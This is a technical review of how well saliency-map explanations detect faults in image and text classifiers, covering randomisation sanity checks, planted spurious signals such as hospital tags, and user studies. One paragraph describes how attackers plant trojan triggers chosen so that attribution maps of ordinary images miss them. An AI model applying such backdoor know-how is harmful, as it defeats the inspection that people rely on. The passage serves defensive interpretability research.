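A saliency map may stay the same after the weights are randomised because the image contains only one object to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A random network responds to the digit because nothing else is there, and the correct map for a trained network also highlights the digit. Similar maps are therefore weak evidence about the explanation method. Yona and Greenfeld suggest that ImageNet has the same problem, since its photographs often show one centred object.

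One remedy is to design tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from what a random network would produce. In one such task, researchers placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group of five classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network, and also for a network trained only on ordinary ImageNet pictures. For the network trained on the pairs, it highlighted only the espresso, which was the photograph the network had to name. In another task, one network learned to recognise digits and another to recognise shapes drawn on the same pictures. Each network's maps highlighted the objects it had learned to recognise.

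These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, but not the narrower claim that it ignores the upper layers. Yona and Greenfeld replaced whole networks, including the lower layers, which do affect the map. A network trained on the pairs may have learned to discard the baboon in those layers. If it had kept both objects until the final layer and chosen between them there, the theory predicts that both would stay highlighted. Randomising only the upper layers of their networks would test this. The evidence is also limited to example pictures, with no measurement of how often the maps were right.

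### What survives randomisation

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder and colleagues) argues that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after weights are randomised. The top-down test leaves the lower layers intact until late in the process. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can, so a faithful map leaves the grass dark before and after the upper layers are randomised.

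Networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past it, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were strongly correlated. LRP maps barely changed, which was correct because the output hadn't changed much either. Before treating an unchanged map as a failure, especially in a test that randomises a single layer, an engineer should check that the randomisation changed the predictions.

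Their third argument concerns large activations. Random weights are as likely to be large for one unit as for another, so units with strong activations tend to keep dominating the sum. Suppose one group of activations is at least five times as large as those in another group of the same size. Binder and colleagues prove that the chance of the weaker group contributing more to a positive output is at most about 6%. If the weaker group has 100 times as many members, the bound rises to 35%, so the effect depends on how rare the strong activations are. The theorem covers only one unit in the next layer.

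Zheng and colleagues doubt that this explains Guided Backpropagation. They computed maps using only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, then only the smallest 10% of those above zero. For the higher layers, the two maps were nearly the same, so the strong activations can't be what keeps the map unchanged. They also deleted most of the upper layers' weights instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. A map that stays the same after randomisation can therefore still change when those layers are damaged in other ways.

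The evidence hardest to reconcile with the 2018 tests comes from occlusion. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the input gradient and Integrated Gradients, the opposite of their order in the randomisation test. However, blurring removes edges, which Guided Backpropagation and LRP tend to highlight. An edge detector might also do well on this test, and including one would have shown whether the result is evidence of faithfulness. Several of the researchers also helped to develop LRP, which scores badly under randomisation.

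Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They advise using the test only as pass or fail, since among the methods that pass, a lower similarity may just mean a noisier map. This seems right, and Guided Backpropagation still fails the test when it is used this way. Their argument about preserved structure is also weaker once every layer is random, because no learned features remain.

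### Repairs to the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, applies SmoothGrad's averaging to each map before comparing maps, so that noisy methods have less of an advantage. The test therefore evaluates a smoothed version of the method, which may not be the version an engineer uses.

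Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps altogether. It randomises the whole network at once and asks whether the map has become more complex. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which applies the test to remote-sensing images, defines the score as

(complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

where complexity is the entropy of a histogram of the attributions. If 90% of the pixels fall in one bin of the histogram and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If randomisation spreads them evenly over four bins, it rises to 2 bits and the score is about 3.3. An edge detector scores 0 because its output doesn't change. A generator of pure noise also scores about 0, which corrects the worst fault of the original comparison.

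But a histogram ignores where the pixels are. If randomisation moved the bright area from the bird to the sky but kept the same mix of values, the score would be 0, even though the map had changed completely. Efficient MPRT also assumes that a random network should have a more complex map than a trained one. That is plausible for many methods, but the original test didn't require it. Neither repair addresses Yona and Greenfeld's objection about the task.

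### Newer models and the choice of measure

The result of a randomisation test can still depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three fully connected layers of VGG16 and tested a variant of LRP. The rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was about 1.00, and a comparison of their edge directions gave 0.99, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. Anyone who reported only SSIM could have claimed that the method responded to the randomisation, although the ranking of the pixels had hardly changed.

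*qZACH-ViT* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. After full randomisation, the rank correlation between patches in the model's built-in explanation and in the original was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, where chance would give 0.10. The cosine similarity was still 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the explanation had clearly failed the test. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for maps without negative values, because unrelated maps can score highly. Two maps of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and unrelated maps that are nearly uniform come close to 1.

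Integrated Gradients changed the most in that test, with a cosine similarity of 0.628. A version of attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, kept a similarity near 1, though its ranking of patches also deteriorated. Attention weights are never negative, so their products might converge in the way that Sixt and colleagues described, but *qZACH-ViT* doesn't test this.

Other studies of transformers provide weaker evidence. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that randomising the attention layers from the top down destroyed its maps, but it supports this only with pictures. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random. Ten layers are a larger share of a small network than of a large one, so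 its results for models of different sizes are hard to compare. It also takes the absolute value of the correlation, so a map whose signs had all reversed would count as unchanged. None of this establishes how gradient-based explanations of large language models behave under randomisation.

### What a pass means

An explanation map can change when the network's weights are randomised and still highlight the wrong regions. For example, if every score in an input-gradient map is moved ten pixels to the right, the new map changes whenever the original does, so it passes all the same randomisation tests. Sarpong and Commey describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed when it randomised the network, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed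 what the model sees", which doesn't follow.

Randomisation is also far more drastic than most bugs. A network that relies on a hospital's tag still has sensible weights in every layer, and a method whose explanations change when all those weights are randomised may still not reveal the reliance on the tag. The bug most like randomisation is an accidental reset of some layers, and a method whose explanations don't depend on those layers would be useless for finding it.

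Failing a randomisation test is more informative than passing it, provided that randomising the weights changed the predictions, the comparison kept the signs of the attribution values, and the task was one where a trained network should rely on different parts of the input than a random one. Repeated tests have found that Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the weights of the upper layers, and there is a mathematical explanation for this. Its maps may still show which parts of an image reach the upper layers, but engineers shouldn't use them to find out how the network chose between classes.

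## Experiments that plant a known bug

Researchers can train a network with a realistic fault, such as reliance on a hospital's tag, and see whether its saliency maps reveal it. This test is closer to everyday debugging than randomising the weights. Because the researchers planted the fault, they know what a correct map should show, provided that the network uses the planted feature and nothing else, which is hard to guarantee.

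### Birds against the sky

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods on four kinds of bug. One was a spurious signal. To plant it, they pasted every bird in the training set onto a picture of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. Given the backgrounds without any animals, the network chose the animal paired with that background in training 97% of the time.

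The researchers compared each method's maps with two ideal answers. The first is a mask that gives all the credit to the background. The second is that mask multiplied by the method's own map of the same background with the animal removed. Every method had an average SSIM between 0.78 and 0.98 when compared with the second answer, and the researchers concluded that the maps identify the spurious background.

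Scores against the first mask were less uniform. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. One squares SmoothGrad's values, and the other, VarGrad, replaces the average of the noisy gradients with their variance. These two had the highest scores against the second mask (0.89 and 0.98), so they rank at the bottom or the top depending on which mask is treated as the ideal answer.

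The second mask makes high scores easier to get because it compares a method partly with itself. An edge detector would match its own mask almost perfectly everywhere outside the animal, even though it doesn't use the network. Guided Backpropagation, which largely ignores the upper layers, scored 0.82 against this mask, and the input gradient scored 0.83.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They found that a network trained on this dataset can be highly accurate when it sees only the background, only the animal, or both. The 97% result shows that the sky is enough for the network to answer "bird", but the network may also use the bird. If it does, a faithful map should highlight both, yet it would score lower for including the bird. Testing the network on birds against bamboo would show whether it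 relies on the animal or the background when they conflict.

### Flipped labels

For the second bug, Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. For a given image, they then compared the map from a network trained with the correct label to the map from a network trained with the wrong one. The two maps had an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so an engineer looking through the maps would be unlikely to spot the mislabelled images.

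This result is to be expected for at least two reasons. First, the network may not have learned the wrong labels. Its training accuracy was 93.2%. If that was measured against the training labels, including the flipped ones, then the network's predictions differed from the labels on 6.8% of the training images, and these could include about two thirds of the flipped ones. If the network still classifies a mislabelled dog as a dog, there is no reason to expect an unusual map for that image.

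The other reason is that a map shows where the evidence is, which may be the same place for either label. In a two-class network, the probability of "dog" is normally one minus the probability of "bird", so their gradients differ only in sign. The study's input-gradient maps kept only absolute values, which removed that difference. A signed map might do better, but an engineer can also just list the training images whose labels differ from the network's predictions.

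### Damaged weights and unfamiliar inputs

The third bug, an accidental reset of the weights, amounts to another randomisation test, and the maps from Guided Backpropagation and several related methods again barely changed. This bug would also cause an obvious fall in accuracy, so an engineer could probably notice it without a map.

The last bug was an input unlike the training data. Adebayo and colleagues tested it with the clothing pictures for which two networks' Integrated Gradients maps looked alike but ranked the pixels differently. For four other methods, the table compares maps from the network trained on clothing with maps from networks trained on digits or ImageNet, averaged over 190 pictures:

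| Method | Digit network: SSIM | Digit network: rank correlation | ImageNet network: SSIM | ImageNet network: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.57 | −0.002 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.54 | 0.001 | 0.46 | −0.010 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

A network that was not trained on shirts can evidently produce a map of a shirt that looks quite normal. For most methods, though, the ranking of the pixels was unrelated to their ranking in the map from the network trained on clothing.

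The study didn't compare networks trained on the same clothing pictures with different seeds, and those might also rank the pixels very differently. A rank correlation near zero could therefore come from the unfamiliar input or just from differences between separately trained networks, so the result doesn't show that a program could detect unfamiliar inputs from the ranking. The flipped-label result doesn't have this problem, because its maps looked alike even though they came from separately trained networks.

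### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) focused on spurious signals and took more care to confirm that the networks relied on them. They trained networks to sort hand radiographs into five age groups, grade knee radiographs for arthritis, and identify ten dog breeds in photographs. In each dataset, they linked one class to a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on every hand radiograph in the pre-puberty group.

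To check whether a network relied on the signal, they took images that lacked it and that the network had not assigned to the linked class. They then added the signal and measured how often the prediction switched to that class. They counted a network as faulty if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. This test is better evidence than accuracy on empty backgrounds because it shows that the signal can override the rest of the image.

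The study has three main measures, all based on SSIM:

- The known-signal measure compares a faulty network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps that a faulty and a sound network produce for an image without the signal. A high score is bad because the faulty network's maps then look normal.
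- The false-alarm measure compares the maps that a faulty and a sound network produce for an image with the signal. A high score is bad because the sound network then seems to rely on the signal too.

A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the sound network's map directly with the ideal one. The results for the hand radiographs were:

| Signal and measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
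|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: sound network against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

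When a faulty network was given a tagged radiograph, its maps matched the tag fairly well. They largely missed the blur, perhaps because blurring removes the sharp detail that these methods tend to highlight. The blur figures call for some caution, though, because another table in the study's appendix gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, with undefined row labels.

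### Highlighting a tag that the network ignores

An engineer who sees a bright tag on a map needs to know how often a sound network would produce the same thing. On the hand radiographs, the faulty network's input gradient map scored 0.65 when compared with the ideal map, and the sound network's scored 0.56. On the dog photographs, the faulty network scored lower, at 0.71 to the sound network's 0.76. By this measure, the highlighted tag was therefore almost useless for telling the two networks apart. Integrated Gradients separated them better on the radiographs (0.67 for the faulty network and 0.46 for the sound one) but hardly at all on the dogs (0.79 and 0.77).

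Some of this probably comes from the tag's appearance. A tag has sharp edges, and gradients can highlight edges even in an untrained network. The study also used Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, which gives more weight to bright pixels, such as white letters on a dark film. Earlier, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) trained networks with known relative feature importance and found that some methods were more likely than others to assign importance to the wrong features.

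A sound network may also respond to the tag a little, because the 10% threshold counts only changes in the predicted class. If adding a tag lowers the network's confidence from 95% to 85%, the network still counts as sound, even though a map that assigns the tag some importance is correct.

### Suspected and unsuspected signals

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations can help an engineer confirm a visible signal she already suspects, but not discover an unsuspected one. One reason is that a map can't highlight a tag in an image that has none. An engineer who suspects the tag can choose a tagged radiograph and ask for the map of the pre-puberty class, and the study advises doing both. If she doesn't suspect it, she has to come across such an image by chance. If one image in 100 has a tag, a random sample of 50 will contain none about 60% of the time. Even if she finds one,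 she has to look at the map for the right class and realise that the tag matters more than the other bright patches.

Once she suspects the tag, however, she hardly needs the map. She can paste the tag onto other radiographs and count how many predictions change, which is how the researchers identified the faulty networks. The maps therefore work best on signals that can be tested more directly.

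The maps can still be useful, because an engineer may first suspect the signal after seeing one. The cause-for-concern measure pessimistically assumes that an engineer who doesn't know about the signal sees only images without it. In the study's training data, every pre-puberty radiograph had a tag, so an engineer who produced maps for a few training images from each class would have seen a tag highlighted. It is less certain that she would have recognised the problem, since participants in the same study didn't reliably reject faulty networks when nobody had warned them about the signal.

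Deliberately hidden faults, such as trojans, are harder to find. To plant a trojan, an attacker trains a network to change its output when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch. The attacker has good reason to choose a trigger that doesn't occur in ordinary test images, because maps of those images then can't highlight it. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) uses planted trojans to test interpretability tools and focuses on feature synthesis, which generates new images instead of explaining existing ones. In principle, a generated image could contain the trigger even if none of the engineer's own images does.

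### How different are two sound networks?

The cause-for-concern scores are the hardest to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues report that maps of untagged images didn't reveal the reliance on the tag. Yet on the hand radiographs, three of the four methods produced maps for the faulty network that looked different from the sound network's maps. Their scores were between 0.35 and 0.39, which they class as weak visual similarity. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.75, made the two networks' maps look much the same.

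But retraining changes a map even when neither network has a fault. If two sound networks with different seeds had an average SSIM of 0.37, a score of 0.37 between a sound and a faulty network would mean that the fault had no visible effect. If two sound networks typically scored 0.80, the same 0.37 would mean that the fault had changed the maps substantially, even on images without a tag.

The researchers trained five networks of each type with different seeds, so they could have compared one sound network with another without any further training. They report averages over the five and say that the standard errors were typically between 0.01 and 0.05, but they don't give this comparison. The standard errors show only how precise the averages are. Until someone makes the comparison for these networks, the cause-for-concern scores can't establish whether the maps contain a warning.

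### Making the planted feature necessary

Zhou and colleagues designed an experiment in which a network can't succeed without the planted feature. They started with photographs of two similar bird species and kept or flipped each label with equal probability, so nothing about the bird predicted the label. They then altered every image with a positive label by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. A network that still predicts the labels accurately must be using the alteration.

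The method also allows a network to depend only partly on the watermark. If the researchers keep 80% of the labels and flip the rest, a network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most 80%. A clearly higher accuracy therefore shows that the network uses the watermark at least some of the time.

They measured the share of the total attribution that falls in the altered region F:

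share(F) = Σ_{i in F} |sᵢ| / Σ_{all i} |sᵢ|

where sᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. The region covers every place where an alteration could appear, even in images that don't have one. This matters because a network may correctly answer "negative" on the grounds that a corner has no watermark, and a map that highlights the empty corner is then right. The 2020 study of birds and dogs didn't allow for this kind of evidence.

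Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks and kept the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy. The share should be close to 100% for these networks. None of the five methods they tested, which included the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the altered region covered 40% of the image. A random map would have scored 40%.

This is strong evidence that the maps assign attribution to pixels that had no useful information. It is weaker evidence that an engineer would miss the fault, because small attributions add up over a large area. Suppose a watermark covers 1% of an image and each of its pixels has an attribution of 1, while every other pixel has 0.01. The watermark gets only about half of the total attribution, but an engineer would easily see it because it is 100 times brighter than anything else on the map. A low share is more worrying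 for large, diffuse alterations such as a change of hue, where the map has no bright spot to point to the fault.

### Planted shortcuts in text

Text classifiers can also learn shortcuts. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, cite earlier findings that sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". To test whether explanations would reveal this kind of problem, they planted three shortcuts in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity:

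- A single special word gives away the label.
- A special word gives away the label only if a second special word is also present.
- Two special words are present, and their order gives away the label.

The researchers enlarged each dataset by 20% by adding examples with the shortcut. For shortcuts that need two words, they also scattered single special words through some of the ordinary examples, so that one such word wasn't enough to predict the label. They then tested the classifiers on texts in which only the shortcut predicted the label. Classifiers trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate on these texts, while those trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The classifiers trained with the shortcut had therefore learned it, and no other words in the test texts could explain their accuracy.

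They scored each explanation by how many shortcut words were at the top of its ranking and by how far down an engineer would have to read to find them all. If the two words of an ordered pair are ranked first and fifth, the top two contain half of the shortcut, and the engineer has to read five words to find both. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT, a widely used transformer.

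The details of a method matter so much here because a classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, and the explanation has to reduce the gradient for that whole list to one score. Suppose the list has two numbers, the word's own values are (1, 1), and the gradient is (3, −3):

| Way of reducing the gradient to one score | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 3 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 4.2 |
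| Gradient times input, summed | 0 |

The same word could rank at the top by one method and near the bottom by another, even with the same classifier and gradient. In one real film review, the word "eastwood" scored highest of all the words by the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared components), lowest by gradient times input, and in the middle by Integrated Gradients. An engineer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names would have found support for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

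Bastings and colleagues recommend planting the kind of shortcut an engineer is worried about and choosing whichever method finds it. This is sensible, but it again requires the engineer to guess what kind of fault she is looking for.

### Teaching a classifier to read the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, address the missing comparison between sound networks. For each planted signal, they trained 100 sound and 100 faulty networks, each from different starting weights. They then trained a classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind to tell whether a map came from a sound or a faulty network. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 networks. Because the classifier has never seen these networks, it can't rely on peculiarities of one training run and must find differences between faulty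 and sound networks in general.

The score is based on information theory. A perfect classifier would have an average loss of 1 bit if the two groups' maps were indistinguishable and 0 if they never overlapped. The real classifiers were usually too weak for their loss to estimate the overlap reliably, so the researchers report accuracy instead, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

They first applied their score and the three measures of Adebayo and colleagues to artificial heat maps. The ideal maps highlight a planted stripe when the network relies on it and the object otherwise, while the random maps are pure noise:

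| Measure | Ideal maps | Random maps |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer divergence score | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Known signal | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Cause for concern | 0.991 | 0.996 |
| False alarm | 0.990 | 0.996 |

The older measures barely distinguish a perfect explanation from noise, and even the ideal maps fail if a high cause-for-concern score counts as bad. This may be partly because SSIM's formula includes small constants to prevent division by zero, which dominate when maps have little contrast. For pixel values between 0 and 1, two unrelated maps with the same average brightness have an SSIM of about 0.01 if the standard deviation of their pixel values is 0.2, but about 0.95 if it is 0.005. Adebayo and colleagues estimated that random images score close to zero, but this baseline evidently doesn't hold for every kind of map.

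Cardozo and colleagues then tested real Integrated Gradients maps on two sets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The "unaffected images" in the table come from classes without a link to the signal, and they don't contain the signal:

| Planted signal | dSprites: all images | dSprites: unaffected images | 3dshapes: all images | 3dshapes: unaffected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
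| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Even maps of clean images clearly contain information about the spurious signal. On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost always right about these images, although a person would see nothing unusual in their maps.

This result is of limited use to an engineer because the classifier learned from 70 networks with exactly the fault in question, so someone had to know about the fault to train it. Because the classifier was nearly perfect even on unaffected images, it may also have detected some general by-product of training on altered data, such as a change in the overall size of the attributions, which would not reveal what the signal is. Training a classifier to recognise networks that rely on a square, then testing it on networks that rely on a stripe, would better model an unknown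 fault.

### Comparing three networks

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, December 2025) proposed a method called OSCAR for cases in which an engineer suspects a shortcut but doesn't know what it looks like. For instance, a network that diagnoses fluid around the lungs might rely on signs of the patient's sex that no radiologist could point to. OSCAR compares the suspect network with two others. One was trained on the same task with data in which the sexes are balanced, and the other was trained to predict the patient's sex.

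The method divides each attribution map into regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. This gives one ranking per network. If the diagnostic network uses signs of sex, its ranking should resemble that of the network that predicts sex. But the two might also agree simply because both look at the middle of the chest, so OSCAR removes whatever agreement the balanced network can account for. With T for the network under test, S for the one that predicts sex, B for the balanced one and r for the correlation between two rankings, the result is the partial correlation:

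r(T, S given B) = [r(T,S) − r(T,B) × r(S,B)] / √([1 − r(T,B)²] × [1 − r(S,B)²])

If all three pairs have a correlation of 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.44. If r(T,S) is 0.64 and the other two correlations are still 0.8, the partial correlation is 0, because the similarity of both networks to the balanced one explains all of their agreement.

Achara and colleagues trained networks on data in which the label was strongly linked to sex. In the chest X-rays, only 50 of 10,000 training images went against the pattern. The partial correlation for chest X-rays was between 0.79 and 0.92 when they used the finer grid or superpixels. Across all their datasets, which also included brain scans and photographs of faces, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As they added more exceptions to the training data, the partial correlation fell towards zero for chest X-rays and became negative for faces. The ordinary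 correlation between the rankings barely changed for chest X-rays, which shows how much the balanced network contributes.

The partial correlations also changed little when the researchers used different seeds to retrain the networks on faces. This fits the suspicion that conclusions about regions survive retraining better than conclusions about pixels. OSCAR averages within regions and then takes medians over a whole test set, and by default it uses Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse. The study didn't measure how stable the individual maps were, so it doesn't show which of these steps matters most.

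The researchers also tested whether the regions they identified affected the predictions. They reduced the influence of regions linked to gender and increased that of regions linked to the task, without retraining the network. For one network that classified hair colour, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75%, while randomly rearranging the weights left it at about 21%. This is much stronger evidence that the regions matter than a correlation would be. The same adjustment did little for chest X-rays, raising accuracy on the worst-served group from 26% to 30% for one network and lowering it slightly for another.

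OSCAR's significance tests probably give p-values that are too small. They shuffle the regions as if each were independent, but a coarse Grad-CAM map gives neighbouring regions similar scores, so there are fewer independent observations than regions. The images also need to be roughly aligned, or the same region will show a lung in one X-ray and a shoulder in another.

OSCAR's main restriction for debugging is that someone has to name the suspected attribute and have labels for it. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on patient sex can use OSCAR without knowing where in the image to look. But if the problem is a hospital tag that nobody has noticed, she has no labels to train the second network with and can't balance the data for the third.

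## Studies of people judging models with these explanations

A saliency map that contains evidence of a bug helps only if someone notices the odd highlight, works out what it means and decides not to use the model. Since 2020, several groups have tested whether people do this by asking them to approve or reject a model, predict its output, or judge whether one of its answers is right.

### Quality testers for a dog classifier

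Alongside their 2020 planted-bug experiments, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a start-up that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions, and maps made with the input gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They judged whether the model was ready to sell, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

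One model was sound, and another had learned to associate each breed with a particular background:

| Map | Sound model: median | Spurious model: median | Sound model: mean | Spurious model: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 4 | 2 | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With Integrated Gradients, participants rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one. With the other two methods, the median rating fell from 4 for the sound model to 2 for the faulty one, and most participants said that the faulty model's maps had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. These two methods did better than the study's summary suggests, since Adebayo and colleagues conclude there that participants failed to identify defective models from the maps. They stress that the ratings varied widely and that some participants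 still recommended the faulty model.

Participants rejected the other faulty models much more firmly. One had a reset final layer, one had trained on random labels, and one had to classify breeds it had never learned. But the participants' stated reasons show that they relied mainly on the wrong predictions, which they could spot without the explanation maps. They had fewer errors to notice in the spurious model, whose predictions were probably mostly right because the researchers showed it dogs on the same backgrounds as in training.

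This makes the spurious model the best test of the maps, but the study had no group that judged it without them. Every beagle stood in a canyon and every pug on a highway, so an attentive participant could have become suspicious even without the maps.

### Adding a control group and a warning

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues fixed this problem. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one group that the dog classifiers might rely on spurious signals and gave the other group no warning. Participants then rated sound and faulty models on the same five-point scale, with one of three kinds of explanation or with only the predictions.

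The first kind was SmoothGrad. The second was TCAV, which scores how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as pictures containing a hospital tag. The third used influence functions to pick out the training examples that mattered most for a prediction. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | No warning: sound | No warning: spurious | Warning: sound | Warning: spurious |
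|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

When participants received no warning, the control group rated the spurious model 4, while groups shown any of the three explanations rated it 3, and each difference from the control group was statistically significant. But training examples also lowered the sound model's rating to 3, so they may just have made people more cautious. SmoothGrad left the sound model's rating at 4, which suggests that participants did learn something about the fault from its maps.

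The warning made little difference to people with SmoothGrad maps. Their medians stayed the same, and their ratings of the spurious model no longer differed significantly from the control group's. The spurious model's median rating fell to 2 only among people with concept scores. This may be because a concept score gives a number for a named signal, whereas people reading a map have to work out what a bright patch means. The warned control group preferred the spurious model to the sound one, so the warning was evidently not much use to people who had no way to check it.

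### Lowering a rating and rejecting a model

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning, because participants did not conclusively reject the spurious model. The median rating was 4 in the control group and 3, the middle of the scale, in the SmoothGrad group. Whether that difference matters depends on how the company uses the ratings. If it releases only models with a median of at least 4, the SmoothGrad group's ratings would have stopped the spurious model and the control group's would not. If it rejects only models rated 1 or 2, it would have released the model in either case.

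A median also doesn't show how much testers disagree. Five testers who choose 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 have the same median as five who all choose 3, but two people in the first group have spotted something they consider serious. The share of participants who gave each model a 1 or a 2 would be more useful for debugging. If 40% rejected the faulty model and 35% rejected the sound one, the maps would be nearly useless. If only 5% rejected the sound one, a company could catch most such faults by asking several testers and investigating every rejection.

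### Predicting what the network will do

A rating depends on how cautious someone is as well as on what they have understood. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested understanding more directly by asking 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants saw 12 similar training images with the network's outputs. Half also saw saliency maps for those 12 images, made with LRP rather than plain gradients.

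Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer in 14. Both groups did worse than someone who always answered "yes", who would have scored 71% because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs (wrongly in four of them).

Participants mostly struggled to predict the network's mistakes. Across all participants, predictions were right 79.4% of the time when the network correctly found the animal, 46.9% when it reported an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% when it missed one. The study's conclusion gives different figures for the mistakes, 49.2% for false reports and 43.8% for missed animals. These fit the other results if they cover only the participants who saw maps. In that case, maps raised accuracy on missed animals from about 30% to 44% and hardly changed accuracy on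 correct detections. That would be mildly encouraging for debugging, but Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't support conclusions about individual kinds of outcome.

The maps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84% of the features listed by the map group were things a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline. Without maps, the figure was 55%, and people mentioned colour and background more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may divert attention from properties such as contrast and lighting, which don't belong to particular pixels. An engineer looking for a fault involving such properties might do better without a map.

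### Bad maps next to good predictions

If people use maps to decide how far to trust a model, a map that makes no sense should lower their trust. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* with 1,058 participants who guessed people's ages from photographs. Most also saw a guess from the same fairly accurate network, and some saw a map. The map was either an Integrated Gradients map of that network, a map of another network that had learned to use the brightness of the background, or a random pattern near the edge of the picture.

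| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Photograph and network's guess | 8.4 | – |
| The same, with the correct map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| The same, with the other network's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| The same, with a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

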